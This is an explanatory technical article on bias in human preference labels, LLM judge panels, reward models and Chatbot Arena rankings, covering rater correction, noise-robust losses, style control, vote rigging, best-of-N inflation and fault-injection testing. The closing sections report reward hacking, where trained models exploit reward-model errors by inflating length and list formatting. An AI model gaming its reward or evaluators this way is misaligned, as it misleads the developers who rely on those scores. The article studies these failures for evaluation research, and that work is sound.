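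Accuracy can also hide random label errors. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of Anthropic-HH pairs and trained two reward models on the result. Swapping 16% of the pairs halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers for the smaller model, and swapping 33% halved it for the larger one, but accuracy did not fall correspondingly. When half of the pairs were swapped, which leaves no information about preference, the correlation between the smaller model's scores and length rose from 0.16 to 0.39. A composite fitted to very noisy labels might likewise develop a length bias that the raters never had.

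### Disagreement is not necessarily bias

Low agreement with human labels can also mean that people want different things. A child may want a simple explanation, while a lawyer may want precise language and edge cases. Such differences help explain why Sprejer and colleagues' composite had an R² of 0.695 when the label was the average of all the personas, but only 0.575 when it was one persona chosen at random.

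The higher figure doesn't mean the composite scores answers more accurately. A composite fitted to randomly chosen personas already estimates their average preference, so both composites should make similar predictions. If they explain the same amount of variance, the averaged labels have 83% (0.575/0.695) of the variance of the single labels, and the other 17% is disagreement between personas.

The average rating is a sensible target for a product with one version for everyone, but it can describe a preference that nobody has. If half the users give a short answer 9 and a long one 5, and the other half do the reverse, both answers average 7. In that case, separate composite scores for the two groups would be more useful than a single one.

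The average also depends on who is in it. Sprejer and colleagues gave each persona equal weight, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption.

Whether a difference counts as bias depends on whose preferences the composite score should represent. A lawyer's demand for caveats should count in a score meant for lawyers, but it would skew one meant for children. A preference for text padded with repetition is easier to call a bias, because few readers would defend it after comparing the padded and unpadded versions.

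### Estimate each rater's offset and scale

If raters use the scale differently, the evaluator can model the label that rater r gives to answer i as

y_ir = a_r + k_r·q_i + e_ir

Here a_r is rater r's offset, k_r is the rater's scale, q_i is the quality of answer i, and e_ir is noise. A rater who compresses 0–10 into 2–8 has an offset of 2 and a scale of 0.6, so a label of 6.2 corresponds to a quality of (6.2 − 2)/0.6 = 7. Dividing by 0.6 also increases that rater's noise by two thirds.

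The model assumes that each rater's habits are stable. It also requires either that raters label some of the same answers or that answers are assigned to raters at random. Otherwise, a rater who gets weaker answers will look harsh. The overlap can be indirect. If Ana and Ben share some answers, and Ben and Carla share others, the evaluator can compare all three.

Overlap reveals only how raters differ from one another. Ferrara and colleagues prove this for pairwise votes. In their model, the probability that rater k prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

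P = σ(r₁ − r₂ + θ_k·(δ₁ − δ₂))

The function σ turns log-odds into a probability, r is an answer's quality, δ is 1 if the answer is long and 0 if not, and θ_k is the rater's bias towards long answers. Adding a constant to the quality of every long answer and subtracting it from every θ_k leaves all the probabilities unchanged. For example, raters with biases of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 when length adds nothing to quality have the same voting probabilities as raters with biases of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 when length adds 1.0. The votes therefore determine how much the raters' biases differ from each other, but the evaluator has to set the overall level of bias by other means.

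Quality control that discards raters who disagree with the majority also misses shared biases. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that annotators' working conditions can bias many of them in the same direction, so their votes still agree.

Ferrara and colleagues applied their model to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In one test, 60 simulated raters tended to favour answers signed with certain kinds of names. Ordinary DPO raised the probability of a favoured kind of name from about 0.5 to at least 0.96, and the corrected version removed 81–95% of that shift. Group-DRO, a method that reweights groups of raters, removed only 4–18%, because it responds to differences between groups and the groups shared most of this bias.

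The correction worked so well partly because the starting model used each kind of name equally often, which supplied the right shared level. For the real votes in MultiPref, nobody knows the right answer length. Ordinary DPO lengthened answers there by 68 to 96 tokens (word fragments), depending on the model, and the correction removed about half of the increase.

The evaluator also has to specify every feature that needs correcting. In the same experiments, a strong length penalty cut answers to 138 tokens but raised the share that used Markdown to 70%, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO. A composite corrected only for length could similarly start to reward lists.

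### Include answers of known quality

Items with known answers can reveal a bias that every rater shares. Examples include questions with a provable solution and pairs in which someone has inserted a factual error into one answer. If label errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 100 labels on such items estimate the raters' average bias with a standard error of 0.15 points, which is small enough to detect a bias of 0.5 points.

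Detecting length bias requires either items with the same mix of lengths as the anchor items described earlier or pairs that differ only in padding. With one vote on each of 100 pairs, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the test would clearly detect a 73% preference for padding but could miss a 57% preference.

The check assumes that the known answers are right and that raters treat these items like any others. It can also show that the raters and the evaluator have different goals. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), people compared recordings of a simulated robot hand handling a pen. Their preferences contradicted the task's programmed reward in 60% of comparisons in one dataset and 55% in the other. Random mistakes shouldn't push the rate above 50%, so the raters may have been judging something the reward doesn't measure.

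Most open-ended writing has no provably correct answer, but a small trusted set can still help find suspicious labels. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* used examples that favoured concise answers to estimate which labels in the larger dataset pushed a reward model away from conciseness. Reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random labels. The method therefore saves reviewing time, but deleting every flagged label automatically would be a mistake because more than half were acceptable.

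### Ask a second group of raters

A second pool of raters can reveal a skew if it doesn't share the first pool's bias. More people recruited from the same website and given the same instructions will probably share it. Specialists, or raters who must justify each choice, provide a better test. If the two pools differ by 0.5 points on the same answers, either at least one pool is skewed or they value different things. Having both pools rate answers whose quality is already known can help show which explanation is right.

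Sometimes the raters are accurate but don't represent the eventual users. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* proposes a correction for this case, based partly on ratings from a language model that imitates particular kinds of people. A doubly robust estimate remains valid if either of two models is right, typically one that predicts the ratings and one that reweights the sample. The correction only addresses who is in the sample, so if the intended users themselves favour padded answers, those answers will still score higher.

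### Use training methods that tolerate wrong labels

Research on learning from mislabelled data is older than language-model judges. One early approach assumes that each label has the same known chance ε of being wrong and adjusts the training loss to compensate. Robust DPO, from 2024, applies this idea to preference pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss as

L_robust = [(1 − ε)·L(w, l) − ε·L(l, w)]/(1 − 2ε)

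L(w, l) is the ordinary loss if the recorded winner w really was better than the loser l, and L(l, w) is the loss with the two reversed. With ε = 0.1, the recorded order gets a weight of 1.125 and the reversed order a weight of −0.125. Averaged over the random errors, the reversed terms cancel, leaving the loss on clean labels. The guide suggests that real error rates are mostly between 5% and 20%.

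The correction assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, which isn't true when raters are biased. Suppose raters choose the worse answer 30% of the time when it is longer and 5% of the time when it is shorter, and the two cases are equally common. The average error rate, ε, is then 17.5%. Using this value, the correction changes the observed shares of correct votes from 70% and 95% to 81% and 119%, when both should be 100%. It fails to remove the length bias and produces an impossible share above 100%.

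*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) studies a family of losses that don't require the error rate. A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) always equals the same constant K, where z is the predicted advantage of the recorded winner. With an error rate of ε, the expected loss is

(1 − ε)·ℓ(z) + ε·ℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε)·ℓ(z) + ε·K

The same predictions minimise this for every ε below one half. If the error rate varies between pairs, each pair is weighted in proportion to 1 − 2ε. In the example above, pairs whose worse answer is longer would get a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.9, so the fit would still favour length whenever it had to compromise between them. If raters prefer the longer answer more than half of the time when it is worse, the model learns to prefer the worse answer in those pairs.

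Claims that a method is robust to very noisy labels need some care. *PaTaRM* (2025) finds that an ordinary reward model falls to chance accuracy when half of the preference labels are flipped at random, while its own method, which also uses written rubrics, loses much less accuracy. But labels flipped at that rate contain no information about which answer people preferred. Any remaining accuracy must come from the underlying language model and the rubrics, which may have their own biases.

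## Rank models from skewed human votes

The previous sections used human labels to fit or check a panel's scores. On Chatbot Arena, the public voting site, the human votes are themselves the scores, and a statistical model combines them into a ranking.

According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the site chooses the two models and hides their names until the visitor has pressed one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. Hiding the names stops visitors from voting for a brand, but they can still vote for length or headings. (The site later became LMArena and is now Arena, which is also the name of the company that runs it.)

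### How votes become a ranking

A model's share of wins depends on its opponents, so a mediocre model that mostly meets weak ones can look strong. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, allows for this by giving each model a strength θ:

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B) = 1/(1 + exp(θ_B − θ_A))

The fit chooses the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, which means maximising

Σ log σ(θ_winner − θ_loser)

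Only differences between models' strengths matter, so the site gives one reference model a fixed score. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) write in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* that the site handles ties by counting each win or loss twice and each tie as one win and one loss.

The published scores follow the Elo convention, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A model with a lead of D points has a 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) chance of winning, which is 51% for 10 points, 57% for 50 and 64% for 100.

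Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, B beats C in 70 of 100, and A never meets C. On the Elo scale, A leads B by 70 points and B leads C by 147, so A is about 218 points ahead of C and should beat it 78% of the time. This assumes that one score per model is enough to predict every matchup. If voters would in fact prefer C to A, no set of scores can represent all three preferences.

A model's score has a standard error of about 347/√n points after n votes against equally strong opponents whose scores are well established. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

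### Random flips and voters who always choose length

Suppose a random fraction e of the votes records the wrong winner. An answer that deserves a share p of the votes then gets

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p(1 − 2e) + e

If each vote is flipped with probability e, the distance of a model's expected head-to-head win rate from 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2e. The win rate stays on the same side of 50% as long as e is below one half.

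Now suppose instead that a fraction f of voters always picks the longer answer and everyone else votes on merit. A long answer that deserves a share p gets

(1 − f)p + f

It wins a majority once f exceeds (1 − 2p)/(2 − 2p). For an answer that deserves 40%, that is one sixth.

| Share the longer answer deserves | With 10% of votes flipped | With 10% of voters always choosing length | Length voters needed for a majority |
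|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 49.2% | 54.1% | 2.0% |
| 45% | 46.0% | 50.5% | 9.1% |
| 40% | 42.0% | 46.0% | 16.7% |
| 30% | 34.0% | 37.0% | 28.6% |

More votes make a ranking with random flips more accurate, but they don't correct for length voters.

One sixth is not extreme, since the 67–69% preference for length that Ferrara and colleagues estimated in MultiPref would result if 34–38% of the annotators always chose the longer answer. However, a model gains less if its answers are only sometimes much longer.

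Random vote flips can still reorder models that are never compared directly. Suppose A beats a weak baseline 95% of the time, a lead of 511 points. B beats C 80% of the time and C beats the baseline 80% of the time, so B leads the baseline by 482 points. If these are the only pairings, flipping 10% of the votes cuts A's lead to 315 points and B's to 363, and B overtakes A. This happens because flips shrink the gap between two models most when the result is lopsided. When all models meet equally often, flips don't change the expected order.

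Chance also affects rankings when scores are close. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier case study in which replacing 10% of the votes with coin tosses moved two models by up to five places.

### Style control

If voters reward length, the ranking formula can include length as a separate cause of winning. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research organisation that then ran the site added four style features to the model:

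P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each β is a model's strength after allowing for style. The features z compare the two answers' length in tokens and their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For a count x, the comparison is

(x_A − x_B)/(x_A + x_B)

which LMSYS then normalised. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure and answers of 20 and 40 tokens by 0.33, although both gaps are 20 tokens.

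The fitted coefficients were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the normalised features are measured in standard deviations, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival wins 56% of the time.

The table shows how the ranks of five models changed. Models can share a rank when their confidence intervals overlap.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both | Hard prompts, before and after both |
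|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |

The top-ranked model stayed first. With both controls, Llama 3.1 405B kept its overall rank and rose only one place on hard prompts, although the announcement lists it among the models that rose substantially.

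LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor and formatting secondary. Yet controlling for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus eight places, compared with two for length alone. A coefficient measures the effect of a typical difference in style, while a model's movement also depends on how much its style differs from its rivals'. The formatting coefficients also pick up part of the length effect when length is left out, because formatted answers tend to be longer. The coefficient for lists was 0.111 without the length control and 0.031 with it.

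LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the control to the number of emojis and how positive the answer's tone is. But a correction fitted to one kind of question may not suit another. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in August 2025 the operator found that style affected votes on search answers differently and went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model for that ranking.

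### When style is part of quality

People may choose a formatted answer because it is easier to use. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of votes on the French government's comparison site, notes that style control removes a bias if presentation sways voters regardless of content, but that if stronger models organise their answers better, style control removes part of what makes them better.

Models that used more formatting lost more points under that study's style control, with a correlation of −0.98. The formula subtracts points in proportion to formatting, which nearly guarantees such a correlation, so the figure can't show which explanation is right.

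Some evidence suggests that people's preference for longer answers is real. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), 32% of participants praised detail in their own words and 12% praised brevity. Participants who more often asked for shorter answers in their other conversations also gave length less weight in their ratings. If people favoured long text purely by reflex, their ratings would probably not match their stated wishes like this.

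It is also hard to separate the effect of a style from the quality of a model that always uses it. Suppose A always writes long answers, B always writes short ones, and A wins 60% of the time. A may be better, or the two may be equally good and voters may prefer long answers, or A may be worse and voters may strongly prefer long answers. If neither model's style ever varies, we can't tell from the votes alone which explanation is right, as with the raters' biases in Ferrara and colleagues' model.

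The regression therefore has to estimate γ largely from answers that are longer or shorter than a model's usual ones, and those answers can also differ in quality. LMSYS points out that writing out the reasoning makes an answer to a hard question longer and may also make it better. The fitted γ would then be too large, and the control would penalise models for explaining their work.

LMSYS said in 2024 that it planned randomised trials to address this. Showing some voters a formatted answer and others the same text without formatting would measure the effect of formatting alone. Users of the ranking would still have to decide whether formatting should count. Someone choosing a chat assistant may want it to, but someone validating a panel of judges on factual accuracy does not. Where the plain and controlled rankings disagree sharply, as with Grok-2 mini, neither rank is a safe reference label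 by itself.

Covariates are easier to justify when they measure something that can't be part of an answer's quality. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. It found that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organisation as the one that had handled the earlier conversation. Since May, its regression has included a term for each bias. Correcting for position is uncontroversial, but correcting for organisation may remove some real differences in quality if a related model continues the conversation better.

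### How few votes decide first place

Even honest votes may not settle the order of the top models. Huang and colleagues searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. Trying every subset would take too long, so they approximated each vote's influence, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the ranking exactly. Every reversal they report is therefore real, though a smaller set might also have changed the leader.

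| Dataset | Who judged | Votes removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

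On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes put GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview, a later release of the same model. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

Such upsets have the most influence because a vote affects a score in proportion to how surprising it is. A loss in an even match has a weight of 0.5, while a loss by a model with a 95% chance of winning has a weight of 0.95. But for a model with 5,000 votes, mostly in even matches, removing one such upset raises the score by only about 0.13 points.

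If GPT-4-1106-preview had about that many votes, the two models' scores were within roughly a quarter of a point of each other, while the standard error of a score was about 5 points. The ranking should have shown them as tied. The site's confidence intervals are meant to show such ties, but they don't solve the problem completely. Huang and colleagues also found rankings based on those intervals in which removing a small share of votes meant a model was no longer the sole leader.

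Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench is more robust because it uses expert annotators and carefully written questions. The annotators can't be the whole explanation, since the version judged by a language model was nearly as robust. MT-Bench also includes only six models in these data, so a wider gap between the top two may be the main reason. Basketball results support this explanation because they don't depend on annotators' preferences, yet removing 17 of 109,892 games still changed the top NBA team.

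### What manipulated votes could do

Added votes can have a similar effect. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested this on about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models and found that hundreds of new votes, less than 0.06% of the total, were enough to raise a model's rank. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that changing the ranking would take roughly a thousand votes. Both studies simulated the added votes offline rather than casting them on the live site.

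These shares are far below any breakdown point, because a small change in scores is enough to swap two close neighbours. The simulations assume that the false votes are counted, so they don't show how many would get past the site's defences today. The second study's researchers worked with the operator to add to those defences, which already included bot protection, rate limits on voting and detection of malicious users. They estimate that the additions make manipulation substantially more expensive.

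*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) argues that even a leaderboard run in good faith is vulnerable if it uses the Bradley–Terry model. Changing the formula would probably not fix this, because any rule that responds to votes can reverse a near tie.

### Private tests and the best of many scores

Choosing which scores to publish can also skew a ranking. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited Chatbot Arena using data on 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 developers. They found that some developers tested several unnamed variants of a model and published only the best score. In early 2025, before Llama 4's release, Meta had 27 such variants on the site and Google had 10. The researchers disclose that many of them work at Cohere, which has models in the ranking.

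Taking the best of N noisy scores inflates the result. If N variants are equally good and each score has a standard error s, the highest score exceeds the true one on average by

gain = m_N·s

where m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, about 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. With 1,000 votes per variant, s is 11 points, so 27 identical variants would yield a gain of about 22 points.

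The size of this effect became the main dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. By the formula, these figures imply standard deviations of 65 and 27 points. Arena replied that the simulation's spread was arbitrary and that its own analysis gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The formula gives 14 points for that case, so Arena's figure is plausible.

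Variants usually differ in quality too, so choosing the better one is a real improvement. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the measurement error is also 10 points, half of the winner's apparent advantage is real. The other half shrinks as new votes arrive, provided the developer can't stop the voting when the score happens to be high. If 3,000 test votes inflated a score by 11 points, another 3,000 votes would reduce the inflation to about 5.5.

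Singh and colleagues also ran a small test on the live site, submitting the same version of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena objected that the confidence intervals overlap, and they do, since the difference is only 1.1 standard errors. But this also confirms the problem, because a developer who publishes the higher of two such scores gains about 6 points on average without improving the model. In a second test, two different versions of the 32-billion-parameter model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap of 2.2 standard errors, so part of it probably reflects a real difference between the versions.

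Arena denied favouring anyone. It said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit variants if there was capacity, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. Even under the same rules, a developer that has the resources to test 27 variants has an advantage over one that doesn't.

### Unequal sampling and retired models

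The site also decides how often each model appears. Singh and colleagues found that individual OpenAI and Google models took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest figure for Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%. More appearances narrow the confidence interval of a model's Bradley–Terry score and give its developer more prompts and votes to learn from, but they don't raise the score by themselves.

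To estimate how much such data help, the same researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples taken from the site. Their win rates against Llama 3.1 8B were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts collected from the site. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. Arena pointed out that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment doesn't measure a gain in human votes. It provides better evidence that a model can fit the site's prompts without improving elsewhere.

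Another disagreement was mostly about what counts as open. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for the share of open-source models and gave 40.9% for open models. The audit's May 2025 version reports 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models whose weights alone are public, which add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Retiring models causes a more serious statistical problem. According to the audit, 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, though the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A retired multilingual model keeps a score based on the older, mostly English prompts.

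Singh and colleagues simulated this with four models, two kinds of task and invented win rates. When the mix of tasks shifted, retiring one model halfway through changed the whole ranking. The simulation shows that the distortion is possible, but its size on the real site is unknown.

### Safeguards as of 2026

The operator has made several changes since the audit, which Arena records by date.

| Date | Change | Problem it reduces |
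|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Keeps only some votes on very common prompts (removes about 10% of votes) | Repeated prompts |
| July 2025 | Removes conversations that try to reveal a model's identity (under 4%) | Votes that aren't blind |
| July 2025 | Gives less weight to frequent pairings | Unequal sampling |
| September 2025 | Removes voters with statistically unusual patterns | Arbitrary votes |
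| September 2025 | Marks scores from private tests as preliminary until enough new votes arrive | Best-of-N inflation |
| January 2026 | Applies the filters more consistently to all votes | Gaps in earlier filtering |

The filters mainly address careless or dishonest votes. A voter who sincerely prefers long answers passes all of them, so only style control corrects for a preference that voters share.

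Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows private testing. Any developer may test several unreleased variants "subject to our system's constraints", and Arena reports the results only to that developer. Singh and colleagues had asked for a fixed public limit and the publication of every score. The policy includes neither, but it does promise a public list of retired models, which they had also requested. Arena has a commercial interest in good relations with developers because it has sold them evaluation services since September 2025, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (2026).

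According to the policy, reweighting also keeps the scores unbiased no matter how often each model appears. This holds if one fixed strength per model explains all the votes. Reweighting can't supply the votes a retired model is missing on newer prompts or undo the selection of the luckiest variant.

Arena lists a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes. At 1,000 votes, the earlier formula gives a 95% margin of about 22 points either way. The ranking code is public, but Arena releases only a fraction of the votes, so outsiders can't fully check how few votes the current first place depends on.

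## Inject faults before use and audit the composite in use

A composite that matches trusted labels can later fail if one of its judges changes or if people start choosing answers by their scores. Fault injection, which means deliberately corrupting scores or labels to see how much the composite changes, can expose some weaknesses before anyone relies on the composite. Others appear only in use, so the composite also needs regular checks.

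### A fault-injection test

1. Fix the decision that the composite serves, such as releasing every model that scores at least 7.
2. Set the failure limit, for example no wrong release while only one judge is biased. An evaluator who sets the limit after seeing the results will be tempted to choose one that the composite meets.
3. Record the clean performance on answers with trusted labels that played no part in fitting the composite. These test labels stay clean throughout.
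4. Corrupt one judge, then several judges in the same direction, then the labels that the composite is fitted to.
5. Repeat each fault at rising rates, for example in 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% of scores.
6. Report the error, the pairs of models in the wrong order and the wrong decisions. Do this separately for a composite fitted before the fault and for one refitted after it.

Error alone doesn't show whether a fault matters. Sprejer and colleagues varied the faults in both judges and labels but reported only R², and they acknowledge leaving out rank measures and the effect on decisions.

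It also helps to compare every corrupted run with a clean run on the same answers. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) does this by pairing faulty records of AI agents working on a patient-data server with their clean originals. It compares how often the judge flags only the faulty record with how often it flags only the original, so a judge that flags everything catches every fault but gets no credit. The study also notes that a fault the judge can't see has no expected effect on this measure. Similarly, if the software clips an injected score back to its old value, the composite will look robust to a fault that never reached it.

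### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Four models have true average scores of 7.4 (A), 7.1 (B), 6.8 (C) and 6.2 (D). The developer releases every model with a composite score of at least 7, so only A and B should pass. Long answers make up 10% of A's output, 10% of B's, 70% of C's and 30% of D's.

The composite is the mean of five judges plus a constant that makes the average composite equal the average human label. Without faults, the composite is exact. The table does not account for noise or the upper end of the scale.

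| Fault | Average error, fitted before | Average error, refitted after | Pairs in the wrong order | Wrong decisions, fitted before | Wrong decisions, refitted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge adds 2 points to every answer | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Three judges add 2 points to every answer | 1.20 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| One judge adds 2 points to long answers | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Two judges add 2 points to long answers | 0.24 | 0.16 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
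| Three judges add 2 points to long answers | 0.36 | 0.24 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Half of the labels are 1 point too high | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Refitting completely removes an offset in the judges, but it is also the only way bad labels can affect the composite. Results from a composite fitted before the fault show the effect of a change nobody has noticed, while refitted results show the effect of a change the evaluator has noticed and tried to correct, so publishing only one set would leave out one of these cases.

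With two or three judges biased towards long answers, refitting reduces the average error but makes the decisions worse. Refitting lowers all four scores by the same amount, which pushes B below 7 but leaves C above 7.

The example also fails the limit suggested in step 2, because a one-point offset in one of the five judges would be enough to release model C, which is only 0.2 points below the threshold.

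### Why random faults look milder than a shared bias

Suppose each judge's score has an independent 20% chance of gaining 3 points. Or suppose all five judges add 3 points to the longest 20% of answers. Both faults corrupt one score in five and raise the average composite by 0.6.

The random faults mostly fall on different judges for different answers, so the composite's error has a standard deviation of 0.54 points. With the shared bias, the standard deviation is 1.2 points.

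The difference is larger when the evaluator compares models. Random faults add 0.6 points to every model on average, which leaves the expected gaps between models unchanged. The shared bias adds 1.5 points to a model that writes long answers half the time and nothing to one that never does.

Acharya and colleagues tested the geometric median on randomly corrupted scores, so their results are weak evidence about shared bias. An evaluator can inject a shared bias by adding points to every judge's score for answers with a particular feature. Altering the answers and having the real judges rescore them is more realistic, because the judges then determine the size of the effect.

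*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) automates this second approach. It generates altered answers, validates them, runs the judge on them and calculates where the judge failed. Some changes, such as a new layout or a paraphrase, should not affect the score, while others should reverse the verdict. Both kinds are necessary because a judge that gave every answer the same score would pass any test of stability.

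### Choose the best of n answers and ask people to rate it

Many systems generate several answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. This is a harder test for a composite than scoring answers one by one, because picking the highest score favours answers the composite overrates as well as good ones.

Suppose quality has variance V among the answers to one prompt, and the composite's error has variance U. If both are normally distributed and independent, the best-scoring of n answers exceeds the average answer by

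composite gain = m_n·√(V + U)

quality gain = composite gain × V/(V + U)

where m_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, as in the calculation for private Arena tests. With V = U = 1, half of the apparent gain is error, as it was for the Arena variants. The best of 4 answers is really 0.73 points better than average and the best of 16 is 1.25 points better, so more choice still helps.

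*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same split for choosing among proposed changes to an AI system. It also considers a single change that actually lowers quality by 1 point, measured with a standard error of 1 point and accepted only if it seems to help. When the developer accepts such a change, the measured effect is too high by 1.53 points on average, so the change looks like a gain of about half a point. Measuring the selected change again on new items removes the inflation due to noise but not any bias in the judges.

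To run a selection test, generate as many answers per prompt as the real system will, and have people rate them without seeing the scores. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, summarizes the result as

recovery = (chosen − random)/(best − random)

The terms are the average ratings, across prompts, of the answer with the highest score, a random answer and the answer that people rated best. A value of zero means that choosing the answer with the highest score is no better than choosing at random.

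On 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four answers each, a GPT-5 judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, but recovery was only 21.0%. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice. The reference scores came with the dataset, so the test didn't compare the judge with fresh human ratings.

Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts, which account for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The correlation among answers to the same prompt was 0.27, which, given those shares of variance, contributes only about 0.06 to the overall 0.47. If scores are normally distributed, the expected recovery equals the correlation within prompts, whatever the number of answers. The judge did slightly worse than that, probably because it gave both answers the same score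 in two thirds of the pairs.

Asking the judge to compare answers directly raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2% in a separate test with two answers per prompt. Some of those pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which inflates the overall figures, and Landesberg reports that the gain was not universal with four answers. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) likewise finds that judges are less accurate at picking out a verified record of an agent's work when it appears with four to seven flawed alternatives than when it appears with one. Part of that fall is unavoidable, because the choice is wrong if any flawed record scores higher than the verified one.

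### Reward-model ensembles and what came after

Researchers saw this problem earlier with reward models trained on human preferences. A language model optimized to score well on a reward model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. Averaging several reward models seemed a natural defence.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Some ensembles combined models that were pretrained separately, while others combined models that shared a pretrained model and differed only in the random seed for the final training. On summaries of Reddit posts, the best-scoring summary beat the original model's output 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared pretraining and 90% with a separately pretrained ensemble. Averaging the reward models' scores worked about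 as well as more cautious rules, such as subtracting the standard deviation from the average.

The ensembles didn't stop reward hacking when the researchers used them to train a model. The share of an assistant's answers formatted as lists rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. All the ensemble members rewarded lists and longer summaries, so averaging their scores made no difference.

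Larger models rather than people supplied the win rates in this study. An evaluator trained on the same preference data as the ensemble detected less reward hacking than one that had never seen the data. A selection test can therefore give false reassurance if its ratings come from a model closely related to the judges.

Eisenstein and colleagues describe their conclusions as more negative than those of Coste and colleagues (2023), who used synthetic labels. Later work, including a 2024 method that averages the reward models' weights, reduced the computing resources that ensembles need, but only for models that shared their pretraining.

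Studies from 2026 broadly agree that ensembles help but don't solve the problem. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had a small model write 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics test problems with known answers. Choosing by the mean of five judges gave a correct answer on 12 problems, against 9 for the best single judge. About 44 problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. Only about 3% of the small model's answers were correct, so the mean achieved roughly 21% of the possible improvement over random choice. None of the more elaborate rules, including CARE, was clearly better than the mean, though with so few correct answers the test could have missed a modest advantage.

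A panel's protection can also fail during training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on the combined verdicts of several evaluators improved at first. Later, its accuracy on mathematics problems fell while the reward kept rising. The same happened with a single evaluator.

The wording of the judge's prompt also affects the scores. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) had judges from several model families score the same 1,920 programs and choose the best of 16. Whether the judges inflated or deflated the scores depended on whether the prompt told them to be strict or lenient. An evaluator should therefore repeat the selection test after rewording a prompt.

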